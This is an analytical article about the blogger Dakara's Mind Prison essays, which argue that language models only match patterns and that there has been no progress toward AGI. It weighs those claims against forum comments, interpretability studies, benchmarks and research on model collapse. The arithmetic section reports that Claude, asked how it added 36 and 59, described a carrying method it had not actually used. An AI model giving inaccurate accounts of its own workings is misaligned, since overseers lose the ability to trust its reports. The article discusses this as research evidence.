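# Dakara's Mind Prison and its case against LLM intelligence and AGI claims

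## Dakara, the Mind Prison and its writing on AI

Mind Prison is a Substack newsletter about liberty, technology and artificial intelligence (AI), written under the pseudonym Dakara. Dakara bills it as "Philosophy for Rebels" and warns readers of a "techno dystopia". In the essays on AI, Dakara argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, imitate intelligence without having any, that the industry has made no progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that AI does a good deal of harm anyway.

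Dakara also writes about subjects other than AI, including Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, the worry that a society that tolerates everyone will let the intolerant destroy it. Dakara responds by defining tolerance very narrowly, as not using force to silence people or push them out of society. Dakara brings the same concern with liberty to the AI essays, which treat chatbots as both a political and a technical problem.

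By 23 April 2024, the Mind Prison newsletter had reached number 32 in Notes From the Desk, a series of short posts. The programmers' website CodeProject also carries that essay (CodeProject's *The question that no LLM can answer and why it is important* (2024)). The essay ends with an assurance that a human makes everything on Mind Prison, including the illustrations, and typically spends hours to days on each article.

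### How a language model works

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, usually billions of them. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

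This training procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. It also gives common material more influence than rare material, because a fact that appears in a million documents changes the parameters many more times than one that appears on a few fan pages. Much of Dakara's case starts from these two features.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* recounts how OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that larger models predicted the next word better, while details of their internal layout made little difference within a wide range. However, larger models needed more training data. The 2020 result helped start a race for computing power, and it is the background to Dakara's complaint that the industry is using brute force.

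After this first stage, a network continues text, which is different from answering questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This complicates the popular description of an LLM as a machine for producing probable text, because this later training rewards answers for being correct or well rated, whether or not they are typical.

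The software produces a reply by running the network on the user's words, picking a next token according to the probabilities, appending it, and running the network again on the longer text. Dakara's 2024 essay illustrates these probabilities with an example. When people asked chatbots for a number between 1 and 100, the answers leaned heavily toward 42. Dakara plausibly attributes this to the number being overrepresented in the training text because of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

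A few more terms come up constantly in this debate:

- A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* describes a range from minor, plausible errors to utterly absurd assertions. The plausible ones are harder to catch.
- A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. *AGI Progress Report*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as drawing one conclusion and using it to draw a more sophisticated one. It helps because each written step becomes part of the text from which the network predicts the next. Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer is a different thing, and the explanation it then produces may have little to do with the computation that took place.
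- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Scores are easy to compare, but a high one can mislead if the test questions, or close relatives of them, were in the training data.

AGI has the least settled meaning of these terms. It is usually defined as a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, which concerns only performance. *AGI Progress Report* uses Wikipedia's definition, the ability to "understand or learn" any intellectual task that humans or other animals can. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 essay by another sceptic, defines it as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems "like a human does", at a human level of competence. A system with no understanding could count as AGI under the first definition if it did the work, but this is much less clear under the other two. So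 "no progress toward AGI" can be a claim about what models do or about how they do it, and different evidence would count against each.

### The AI essays

The 2024 essay rests on a single test. Dakara asked four leading models of the day which episode of *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American sitcom, was about mind reading. The correct answer is "Seer Gilligan", and none of them gave it. GPT-4 named a real episode about something else. Gemini 1.5 gave a nonexistent title, "The Mind Reader". Opus and Llama 3 replied that there was no such episode. Dakara counts only the first two answers as hallucinations, but all four qualify under the definition above, because a confident denial of a real episode is also a false statement.

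Llama 3 gave the oddest result. Asked to list episodes, it produced the title "Seer Gilligan" and then retracted it in the same line. Dakara also used Infini-gram, a tool that searches large text collections for exact phrases, and found both the title and a description of the episode. Meta has not released Llama 3's training data, so the search is strong circumstantial evidence of what the model was trained on, though not quite proof. Dakara argued that the model had been trained on the information but did not reliably reproduce it.

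The essay concludes from the sitcom example that LLM output depends more on how common something is in the data than on logic, that users cannot tell how reliable a given answer is, and that LLMs will neither find neglected truths nor invent new concepts. One example is weak support for such broad conclusions. A reader replied that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had named the right episode on the first attempt. Grok may have searched the web, which Dakara had explicitly exempted, so the reply doesn't refute the essay. It does show how easily a newer model could disprove a title of the form "no LLM can".

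The main essays after that one are these:

- "Why LLMs Don't Ask for Calculators" (published by April 2025) deals with arithmetic and includes a chart of how accurately models multiply.
- The "impossible LLM vision test" (online by April 2025) asks models to judge lengths in images that Dakara designed to fall slightly outside familiar patterns.
- "We Have Made No Progress Toward AGI" (April 2025) makes the broadest argument, that current systems are brute-force pattern matchers and that real progress would look different.
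- "The Hallucination Machine" (June 2025) takes for its title the fault that the *Gilligan's Island* question had exposed.
- "I Could Have Lived Without AI" (20 October 2025) turns to whether the technology is worth having.

Two other essays state their theses in their titles. "AI Alignment: Why Solving It Is Impossible" is about the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. The other is "AI Hallucinations: Proven Unsolvable – What Do We Do?"

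Dakara's underlying view seems to have changed little over these eighteen months. The 2024 essay already argues that LLMs depend on common data, are unreliable and cause social damage. By April 2025 Dakara had turned the first two points into a thesis about the whole field. A Hacker News commenter, TimTheTinker, quotes the key premise from that essay, which is that LLMs will always be unreliable because "edge cases outside common data are infinite". An edge case is a task unlike the common examples in the training data. Dakara's proposed test of progress, whether capability rises while the data and effort that go into training fall, appears to be new in 2025. The October essay focuses more on costs and benefits. According to the commenter teunlao, whose remarks are preserved on the Hacker News mirror frontpage, it draws on a study by the research group METR in which AI was supposed to make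 work 20% faster but the measured effect was 19% slower work.

### The comments by 13years

Much of what could be taken for Dakara's reply to critics comes from 13years (2025), a user of Hacker News, a forum where programmers share and discuss links. This user may or may not be Dakara. On 23 April 2025, 13years submitted *We Have Made No Progress Toward AGI* to the forum and then posted thirteen comments defending it. The same user submitted "I Could Have Lived Without AI" in October.

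13years's comments show close familiarity with Mind Prison. When a critic, maebert, objected that the essay never defined intelligence or how to measure progress toward it, 13years replied with a passage in quotation marks that set out two signals of progress. In another exchange, 13years linked to the vision test. But 13years never claimed in the thread to have written any of this material. When SpicyLemonZest described how "the author" had constructed the vision test, 13years argued the substance without claiming to be that author.

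So the comments are good evidence of how a committed defender reads the essay, and they don't establish what Dakara thinks. This matters most where 13years gives ground. "Essentially, pattern matching can outperform humans at many tasks," 13years wrote, comparing LLMs to calculators. The same user had "no doubt" that a model with millions of suitable training examples could pass the vision test reliably. If Dakara agrees, their position is milder than the titles suggest. (The name Dakara is no safer as a guide, since other people online use it too. A post under that name needs some link to Mind Prison before it counts as this author's.)

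### Understanding, capability and benefit

Dakara's essays conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a model understands the concepts behind words or, as Dakara claims, only reproduces regularities in its training data. The second is which tasks a model completes and how often. The third is whether its use leaves people better or worse off.

A system can be good at a task without understanding it. A pocket calculator understands nothing and beats every human at arithmetic, and both 13years and *AGI Progress Report* use it to make that point about LLMs. A child can also understand long division and still get half the sums wrong. Skill doesn't guarantee benefit either, since a program that writes convincing spam may be very good at its task but make the world worse.

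The 2024 essay covers understanding, capability and harm in under a page. Dakara first says that LLMs do not reason over data in the way most people imagine, and infers that they cannot produce new concepts or dependable automation. The essay ends with a list of harms that includes the loss of privacy and liberty, social manipulation and a "post-truth society".

The step from understanding to capability is the one that evidence can test. If models lack understanding, and unfamiliar tasks require it, then models should fail on those tasks. If they succeed, either they have some understanding or the tasks did not require it, and both possibilities undermine the inference. A defender could reply that the training data must have covered the task in some form, and the remark by 13years about millions of examples suggests this reply. It is sometimes correct, but someone who gives it after every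 success is no longer making a prediction. A fair test requires some way to tell which tasks are unfamiliar before the models attempt them.

Dakara can consistently hold that LLMs are unintelligent, too unreliable to use, and still dangerous to society, because harm does not require intelligence or even much accuracy. Dakara calls it ironic that LLMs fail at the uses that attract the investment and do well at the ones nobody should want. The explanation, in teunlao's summary of the October essay, is that a spammer who generates ten thousand fake accounts never checks whether each one works, while a programmer who uses AI to write code has to check every function. Unreliability is therefore a serious problem for careful users but hardly matters to careless or malicious ones.

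The benefits may still be large, depending on how much harm an error does and how hard it is to spot, which vary a lot from one job to the next. SpicyLemonZest reported seeing value in first-line customer support from suggestions that worked 60% of the time, because a bot could offer a suggestion in ten seconds, while a human agent would take five to ten minutes to reach the phone. Another commenter, namaria, replied that they would take their business elsewhere at that rate. Both accepted the 60% figure, and neither argument depended on whether the bot understood the customers.

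Several objections to the April 2025 essay miss its argument for a related reason, because they address what models can do rather than whether they understand. The commenter ebiester pointed out that OpenAI's o3, then a new model, wrote better than most students leaving high school. Someone who denies that models understand can accept this. It counts against Dakara only where the essay makes claims about performance. For example, a passage that a commenter quoted predicts that LLM architectures will not produce groundbreaking new theories in science and technology. Whether that prediction holds depends on what the models go on to produce, whichever account of understanding is right.

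## The argument that language models do not understand

Dakara infers that LLMs only match patterns from the way they fail. Put together from the 2024 essay and the comments by 13years, the argument runs like this:

1. A system that understands a concept can apply it from its rules or from a single example.
2. LLMs need vast numbers of examples, and they fail on tasks just outside those examples.
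3. So LLMs do not understand the concepts. They reproduce patterns in their training data.

If both premises are true, it follows that LLMs don't understand. The further claim that they reproduce patterns is meant to explain their failures, but those failures could also have other causes, such as poor visual perception or a slip in a long calculation. The 2024 essay, which CodeProject republished, supports the pattern explanation with a quotation saying that nobody can store reality in a "compressed lookup table" and that a model can only guess at an outcome missing from its training data.

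LLMs aren't simple lookup tables, though. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to at least 4 to 15 terabytes, so the model is 30 to 100 times too small to hold the text. It can still memorise particular passages, and compression doesn't amount to understanding, since a zip program compresses text too. But a model this small has to extract some regularities from the text, and the dispute is about how general they are.

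13years illustrates the first premise with chess: a person can play from the instruction manual without ever having watched a game. Another commenter replied "Citation needed", but many people surely can, at least at a low standard. However, someone who opens a chess manual already has years of experience with language, boards, turns and other games. They should be compared with a trained LLM that receives unfamiliar rules in its prompt, but 13years compares them with a network that starts from nothing. The commenter maebert similarly argued that evolution has already shaped the human brain for language, so a child's learning may resemble the further training of an existing model.

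In 2025, researchers at Apple ran something close to the fair test when they gave models the algorithm for solving a puzzle, so the models only had to follow the steps. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told the AI critic Gary Marcus that this did not help performance at all. Marcus quotes the message in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Dakara's second premise, because the models' failures can't be blamed on nobody having explained the rule.

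The evidence from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is still not decisive. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A solver who knew the rule perfectly and made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete those 1,023 moves without an error in only about 36% of attempts. Mirzadeh anticipated the reply that people have limits too, and based the case on the models' written reasoning, which did not look logical to the researchers.

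### Arithmetic

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. Researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate parts of the network, substitute it for those parts, and follow individual steps through the replacement. The results therefore describe a close approximation of the model.

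Two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither process carries a one, but when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

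Dakara's April 2025 essay appears to use this mismatch as evidence that the model doesn't understand what it is doing, since several commenters respond to that point. One of them, thisisnotauser, wrote that they would do the sum the same way and tell the same lie about it afterwards. This is a decent argument about the method, because estimating the size and working out the last digit separately is a legitimate way to add, and it is more general than recalling that 36 + 59 = 95. Anthropic's researchers also found that the model uses its component for adding 6 and 9 in quite different contexts, such as predicting a journal's publication year from its volume number. Even if this component is only a learned table of digit pairs, as a sceptic could argue, schoolchildren also memorise that table.

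Multiplication is harder for LLMs, and Dakara's "Why LLMs Don't Ask for Calculators" charts how badly they do at it. The commenter advisedwang wanted to see the same chart with chain of thought, which seems like the right request. Long multiplication produces partial products that the solver needs at the end, and a model that answers immediately has nowhere to write them down.

For the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication*, researchers trained small models, with between 2 and 12 layers, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Under standard training, all of them scored below 1%. The researchers then added a training objective that pushed the model to keep track of running sums, and the two-layer model reached 99% without writing out any steps. They found that it had learned to store partial products and retrieve them later. Dakara can fairly say that ordinary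 training left these models with useless surface patterns, but the two-layer model's success rules out the stronger claim that this kind of network can't learn the procedure.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out which algorithms it had learned. They then copied its parameters into a larger model, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both operations. Gilestro cites work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their network first memorised examples, then later in training switched to representing numbers as angles and adding them with trigonometric identities, which gives the right answer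 for pairs it has never seen.

Some early arithmetic failures came from the way models split numbers into tokens. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* points out that in GPT-3, "2020" was a single token, so the network received an arbitrary code instead of four digits. To work out 2020 + 1, it had to memorise which codes followed which. Newer models split numbers into pieces of fixed length, counted from the right, and their arithmetic is much better.

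Language models had improved at arithmetic by late 2025 but were still unreliable. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) gave five leading models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 everyday calculations in areas such as finance and health. The models got between 45% and 63% right. The researchers work for a company that makes online calculators, so they had an interest in the outcome, and 35% of the errors were rounding errors, which are weak evidence about understanding. But another 33% were plain calculation mistakes. This fits the finding in *Comprehension Without Competence* that LLMs often state a correct principle and then fail to apply it reliably. That paper attributes the failures to faulty execution and credits the models with a kind of comprehension, so it supports Dakara's observation of such failures better than the conclusion that the models do not understand.

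### The line-length test

Dakara's "impossible LLM vision test" requires models to compare lengths in a picture. 13years claimed that no model "actually understands the most fundamental concept of length" and that some had picked exactly the opposite of the right answer. 13years did not name the models, so the claim is best read as covering the leading systems of spring 2025.

SpicyLemonZest objected that this is a test of vision. Dakara had to adjust the images until the models failed, and a language model with poor vision would fail whether or not it had the concept of length. 13years replied that the image was not an optical illusion and that no human would give such answers. That is a good reason to think that models see very differently from people, but we can't tell from it whether they failed to see the image correctly or failed to understand it.

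Other research shows that models did struggle with simple pictures. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, gave four leading models seven tasks that used only basic shapes such as lines and circles, modelled on optometrists' acuity tests. The researchers suggest that the models may extract features from an image before considering the question, like a person who has to describe a picture before hearing what they will be asked about it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed the tasks but objected to the word "blind", on the grounds that failing to count letters doesn't make a language model useless either.

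*ZeroBench* took the idea of an impossible test further. Its creators wrote 100 visual questions and kept only those that the leading models failed, so the initial score was 0% by design. Over the following year, they tested 26 newer systems. The best scores rose to 19% for at least one correct answer in five tries and 6% for five correct answers. Most failures were in counting objects and recognising details.

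A more recent benchmark gives Dakara's argument more support. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested people and models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Stronger models have come out since, but a gap this large on tasks that people find easy is hard to dismiss.

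However, the gap looks mostly perceptual. A model that lacked concepts like number should also do badly at reasoning and coding, and Claude Fable 5 does not. *ZeroBench* likewise attributes most of the failures it found to visual interpretation.

The *ZeroBench* scores support Dakara's complaint about reliability. The best score for solving a question at least once in five tries was about three times the best score for solving it in all five. Some of the extra successes may have been lucky guesses, but a person who has worked out how to answer a question can usually do it again.

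A very useful control for the line-length test would be to give the model the same lengths in words and ask which is greater. A model that passes in text but fails with the picture has some concept of length that it can't apply to the picture.

### Self-knowledge

The 2024 essay argues that an LLM "does not know what it knows and what it does not". 13years went further and called LLMs "equally confident in everything". The title of the calculator essay presumably makes the same point, since a system aware of its weakness at arithmetic would ask for help.

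One ability at issue is judging whether an answer is likely to be right. Gilestro cites a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found that LLMs' estimates of whether their own answers were correct were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80% likely to be right were right roughly 80% of the time. Larger models did better. So "equally confident" is false if it refers to what models can estimate, although they may still present a doubtful answer in confident prose.

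The other ability is reporting how an answer came about, which Claude did incorrectly for 36 + 59. The most popular reply in the April 2025 discussion was that people do this too. A commenter called ebiester wrote that humans tell you how they think, but apparently that isn't how they really think. Another, ary, answered that human failings don't show an LLM to be intelligent. Both are right, because false self-reports are compatible with intelligence but don't prove it.

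The commenter xg15 objected that Dakara had confused such after-the-fact explanations with a chain of thought written before the answer. xg15 argued that a model has to invent an explanation given afterwards because it kept no record of its calculation. The objection is broadly correct but overstated. The network can use stored internal results from earlier tokens when it writes later ones, so some trace of the calculation survives. A written step may also matter less to the final answer than it appears to, since the network doesn't have to rely on it.

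*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) tested whether models can use such internal traces. The researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because they had chosen the concept, they could check whether the model's answer was correct. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

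A model with no access to its own states should almost never name the right concept, so a 20% success rate is evidence against the claim that LLMs have no self-reflection. That rate is also far too low to justify trusting a model's account of itself. Research with this technique has continued, and Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 on attempts to determine how far this capacity extends.

### The mimicry objection

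Gilestro's main argument is about the logic of the debate. Gilestro defines the "mimicry trap" in three parts: people already believe that some kind of thing can't be intelligent, it behaves in a way that would normally count as evidence of intelligence, and they reinterpret the behaviour as mere imitation to preserve their belief. The examples include crows and bees, whose feats scientists attributed to instinct for decades, and Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. A panel of eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her to establish that she had written her own poems, and Thomas Jefferson then denied that she was a poet anyway.

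The test Gilestro proposes is to ask sceptics what would change their minds. A good answer has to describe something measurable, apply equally to people and animals, and be fixed before the results come in. Otherwise "real understanding" becomes a property that makes no difference to anything we could observe. In terms of probability, if the evidence is equally likely with and without this property, then

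P(evidence | understanding) = P(evidence | no understanding),

and no amount of evidence should move anyone's opinion in either direction.

Dakara does better on this test than some more academic sceptics. Gilestro mainly criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines intelligence as requiring a system to process meaning and describes LLMs as working only on form, so his conclusion that they are not intelligent follows whatever the models do. Dakara makes real predictions by pointing to particular tasks that a model could pass, such as naming a sitcom episode or comparing two lengths.

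The argument runs into trouble when models succeed, because a defender who attributes every success to the training data, as 13years was ready to do for the vision test, falls into Gilestro's trap. AI solutions to open math problems are an obvious place to look for tasks outside the training data, since nobody had written the answers down.

13years also argued from how LLMs work, calling them "probability machines". Gilestro replied that neurons only pass on electrical signals, yet nobody concludes that brains can't reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports a similar point with an experiment comparing people with 46 open-weight models on everyday reasoning. People and models both missed an item in which somebody turns on the stove but the correct answer is that the soup gets colder. People who got a question wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong again, so their errors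 weren't just carelessness. If people reason partly by matching patterns, finding pattern matching in an LLM doesn't show that it understands nothing.

Gilestro's position is vulnerable because it defines intelligence by what a system can do, especially in new situations, and Dakara could reject that definition. Gilestro concedes that the evidence so far has not refuted several serious objections. One is about grounding, since an LLM's words may lack the connection to perception and action that ties a person's word "length" to actual lengths. But this is a different argument from Dakara's, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

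Dakara's argument relies on models' mistakes, so its strength depends on how strongly a mistake indicates a lack of understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the concept of length would fail a picture test 90% of the time, and a model that had the concept but processed images poorly would fail it 80% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, after seeing a failure, be about 53% confident that the concept is missing. If poor image processing were ruled out, and a model with the concept would fail only 5% of the time, the same failure should make them about 95% confident. When a designer keeps changing the image until the models fail, failure is guaranteed and is almost no evidence of a missing concept. It is more informative to know how little the designer had to change and whether people find the resulting image just as hard.

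Odd failures can show that a model lacks understanding, but only with controls that are missing from most of Dakara's examples. The strongest evidence would be a model getting a concept wrong in both words and pictures, even after someone has explained the rule, on problems short enough that a slip is unlikely. In the Apple experiment, the models were given the rule, but the problems were arguably too long. On current evidence, the leading models reason well about many things in text, apply what they know inconsistently, and often fail at easy visual tasks. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of understanding, but it also differs from how a person who understood would behave.

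## The argument that there has been no progress toward AGI

Dakara's April 2025 essay, "We Have Made No Progress Toward AGI", rests on two premises. The commenter TimTheTinker quoted both in the discussion that 13years started:

- Real progress toward intelligence would let developers get by with less and less training data and power, but they are using more of both.
- LLMs are "data bound" and will always be unreliable, because there are infinitely many edge cases outside common data.

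On this view, the industry's growing spending is evidence against progress toward AGI, because companies are improving performance by using more text and electricity, and there will always be more unfamiliar cases.

The premises don't imply any date for AGI. Dakara's alignment essay calls it a future technology that nobody yet knows how to build, which is a reason to distrust any forecast made by extending a trend line. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and says that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. It says explicitly that AGI will take as long as solving all six, which is hard to predict. But someone who doesn't know what is missing also can't be confident that it will take a long time to find.

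The commenter maebert complained that the essay never defines intelligence, and suspected that it relied on an unstated definition left over from the 1950s, when AI meant "proper logic and algebra". 13years replied by quoting two signals of progress: capability rising while data and training effort fall, and a model that can train on its own output without deteriorating. maebert agreed that both were helpful metrics but said that neither defined intelligence. 13years replied that maebert had only asked for a measure of meaningful progress, and that nobody can define intelligence precisely.

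13years has a point, since people built useful thermometers long before anyone knew what heat was. The missing definition is a bigger problem for the title, because a claim of *no* progress requires some idea of what AGI is. Without a definition, it is also easy to change the standard after each new result. The two signals are the most useful part of the argument because a defender committed to them in April 2025, so later evidence can count for or against them.

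### Capability and training effort

The efficiency premise has an intuitive basis. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child in their early teens has heard around 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language.

However, it isn't obvious that developing intelligence has to take few resources. Another commenter, mlsu, estimated that plants have captured around 10^30 joules of sunlight over three billion years, counted all of it as energy that went into making humans clever, and concluded that machines trained on far less would not surpass humanity. That greatly overstates the energy intelligence required, since most of it had nothing to do with brains. Still, the only process known to have produced general intelligence was extremely wasteful, which counts against treating high consumption as a sign of being on the wrong path.

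The first signal is easier to test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They assumed that a model with capability *C* scores

σ(α(*C* − *D*))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and α = 4, GPT-4 would score about 17% and GPT-5 about 93%.

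This method makes no assumption about how capability changes with time or computation. The best models nevertheless improved at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues then used the scale to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today should take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

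In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, released in 2023. If that is right, these much stronger models took at most about five times as much computation as GPT-4.

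For a fixed level of capability, then, the first signal has appeared, at least for computation. There has been a lot of progress by the first standard in the quoted passage, a better ratio of capability to effort. The second standard, that effort must fall while capability rises, is much stricter. Companies mostly use efficiency gains to build stronger models, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Dakara can't infer a lack of progress from rising total spending, because spending can rise even while efficiency improves rapidly.

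Dakara could make better replies. The sixfold estimate measures computation, not data, and training sets have grown. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, a fiftieth of Llama 3's total. The estimate may also overstate the savings, because a small model that learns from a larger model's outputs seems to need little computation only if you leave out the computation used to train the larger one. And the estimate relies on benchmarks, which Dakara's defenders don't trust.

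### Benchmarks and paid work

13years argued on 23 April 2025 that claims based on benchmarks "don't hold up in the real world", and called progress measured by them "terribly flawed". 13years reasoned that a model can answer the kinds of question it has trained on heavily but breaks down on others.

Many people who build benchmarks would accept part of this. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months, because the leading models all score near the top. Their single scale also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and also getting harder to measure.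 Flawed benchmarks make it hard to say how much models have improved, but they are weak evidence that models haven't improved at all.

One alternative that needs no exam questions is pretraining loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the text that actually came next. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in December 2026, after OpenAI had published its own, and loss falls over time at both companies. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from later reinforcement learning. Dakara could also reply that a better pattern matcher would predict text better too.

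Performance on paid work is more informative. When maebert pressed 13years on definitions, 13years said that beyond the two signals, the only thing left was "observing performance in the real world". The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes close to measuring that. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often human judges rate the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% and two other recent models about 21%.

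That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on work that people had been willing to pay for. It is very hard to reconcile with "no progress" if AGI means doing the full range of human intellectual work, but the index provides little evidence either way if AGI means thinking the way people do. Agents still fall short of the professional on more than half of the projects, which matters a great deal to a client who can't tell in advance which projects those will be.

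### Training on a model's own output

The second signal is the absence of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a language model on text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models got steadily worse. They lost rare material first, and eventually their output bore little resemblance to the original text.

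To see why, suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and keeps repeating this. A sample tends to miss the extremes, so with the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37% of its original value. The procedure cannot restore what an earlier sample left out.

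Companies don't have to train this way. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models collapsed when each generation's synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the original human data and allowed to accumulate. They also proved that, with accumulation, the error of a simple statistical model stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow. This largely answers the practical worry that AI-written text will ruin future models. The result doesn't pass the test that 13years quoted, because that test specifies a closed system.

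Self-play comes closer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human examples, and became stronger than any earlier Go program. It avoided collapse because the rules determine who won each game, so training could strengthen the moves that led to wins. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Its model generates short programming problems and tries to solve them, while separate software runs the code to check the answers. The model improved at coding and mathematics without human-written problems, although it had already been trained on human text.

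Whether these systems are "closed" depends on whether the checker counts as part of the system. If it does, AlphaGo Zero passed the test eight years before the essay, though hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. If it doesn't, a person would probably fail too, since people also drift into error without any feedback from the world. maebert concluded that avoiding collapse may be necessary for intelligence but can't be sufficient, which seems right. This signal is a much less useful measure of progress toward AGI than the one about training effort.

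### Hallucination and reliability

The number of edge cases alone doesn't show that more training will never make LLMs reliable, which is the conclusion the edge-case premise is supposed to support. There are infinitely many addition problems, and a short procedure solves them all. Even where a model has no such procedure, its reliability for users depends on how often edge cases come up and how often the model gets them wrong. If 1% of requests are edge cases and the model fails on a fifth of those, edge cases cause errors in 0.2% of requests, however many edge cases are possible.

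Dakara has conceded part of this. In a later online discussion of the *Gilligan's Island* question, they wrote that bigger models and more training increase what a model can retrieve, so they were not surprised that some could now answer it. They still held that hallucinations will never go away with this type of architecture, and cited their essay "AI Hallucinations: Proven Unsolvable – What Do We Do?"

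There are proofs of something like this. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* concludes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and undecidable problems such as the halting problem that no change to the architecture, the data or the fact-checking can eliminate hallucination. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure answers this correctly for every program. An LLM is itself a computer program, so if it has to answer this question yes or no every time, it must sometimes be wrong.

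A result like this applies to any computer program, including a hypothetical AGI, so it can't show that LLMs in particular are on the wrong path. It also gives no error rate. A system could satisfy the theorem and still be extremely reliable if it was wrong only about bizarre programs nobody would write. Finally, the argument applies only if the model has to answer. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid giving a false answer.

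*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, makes that last option central and partly agrees with Dakara. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and a model can learn them only if they appear often enough in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear just once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. This is very close to Dakara's explanation of the sitcom failure.

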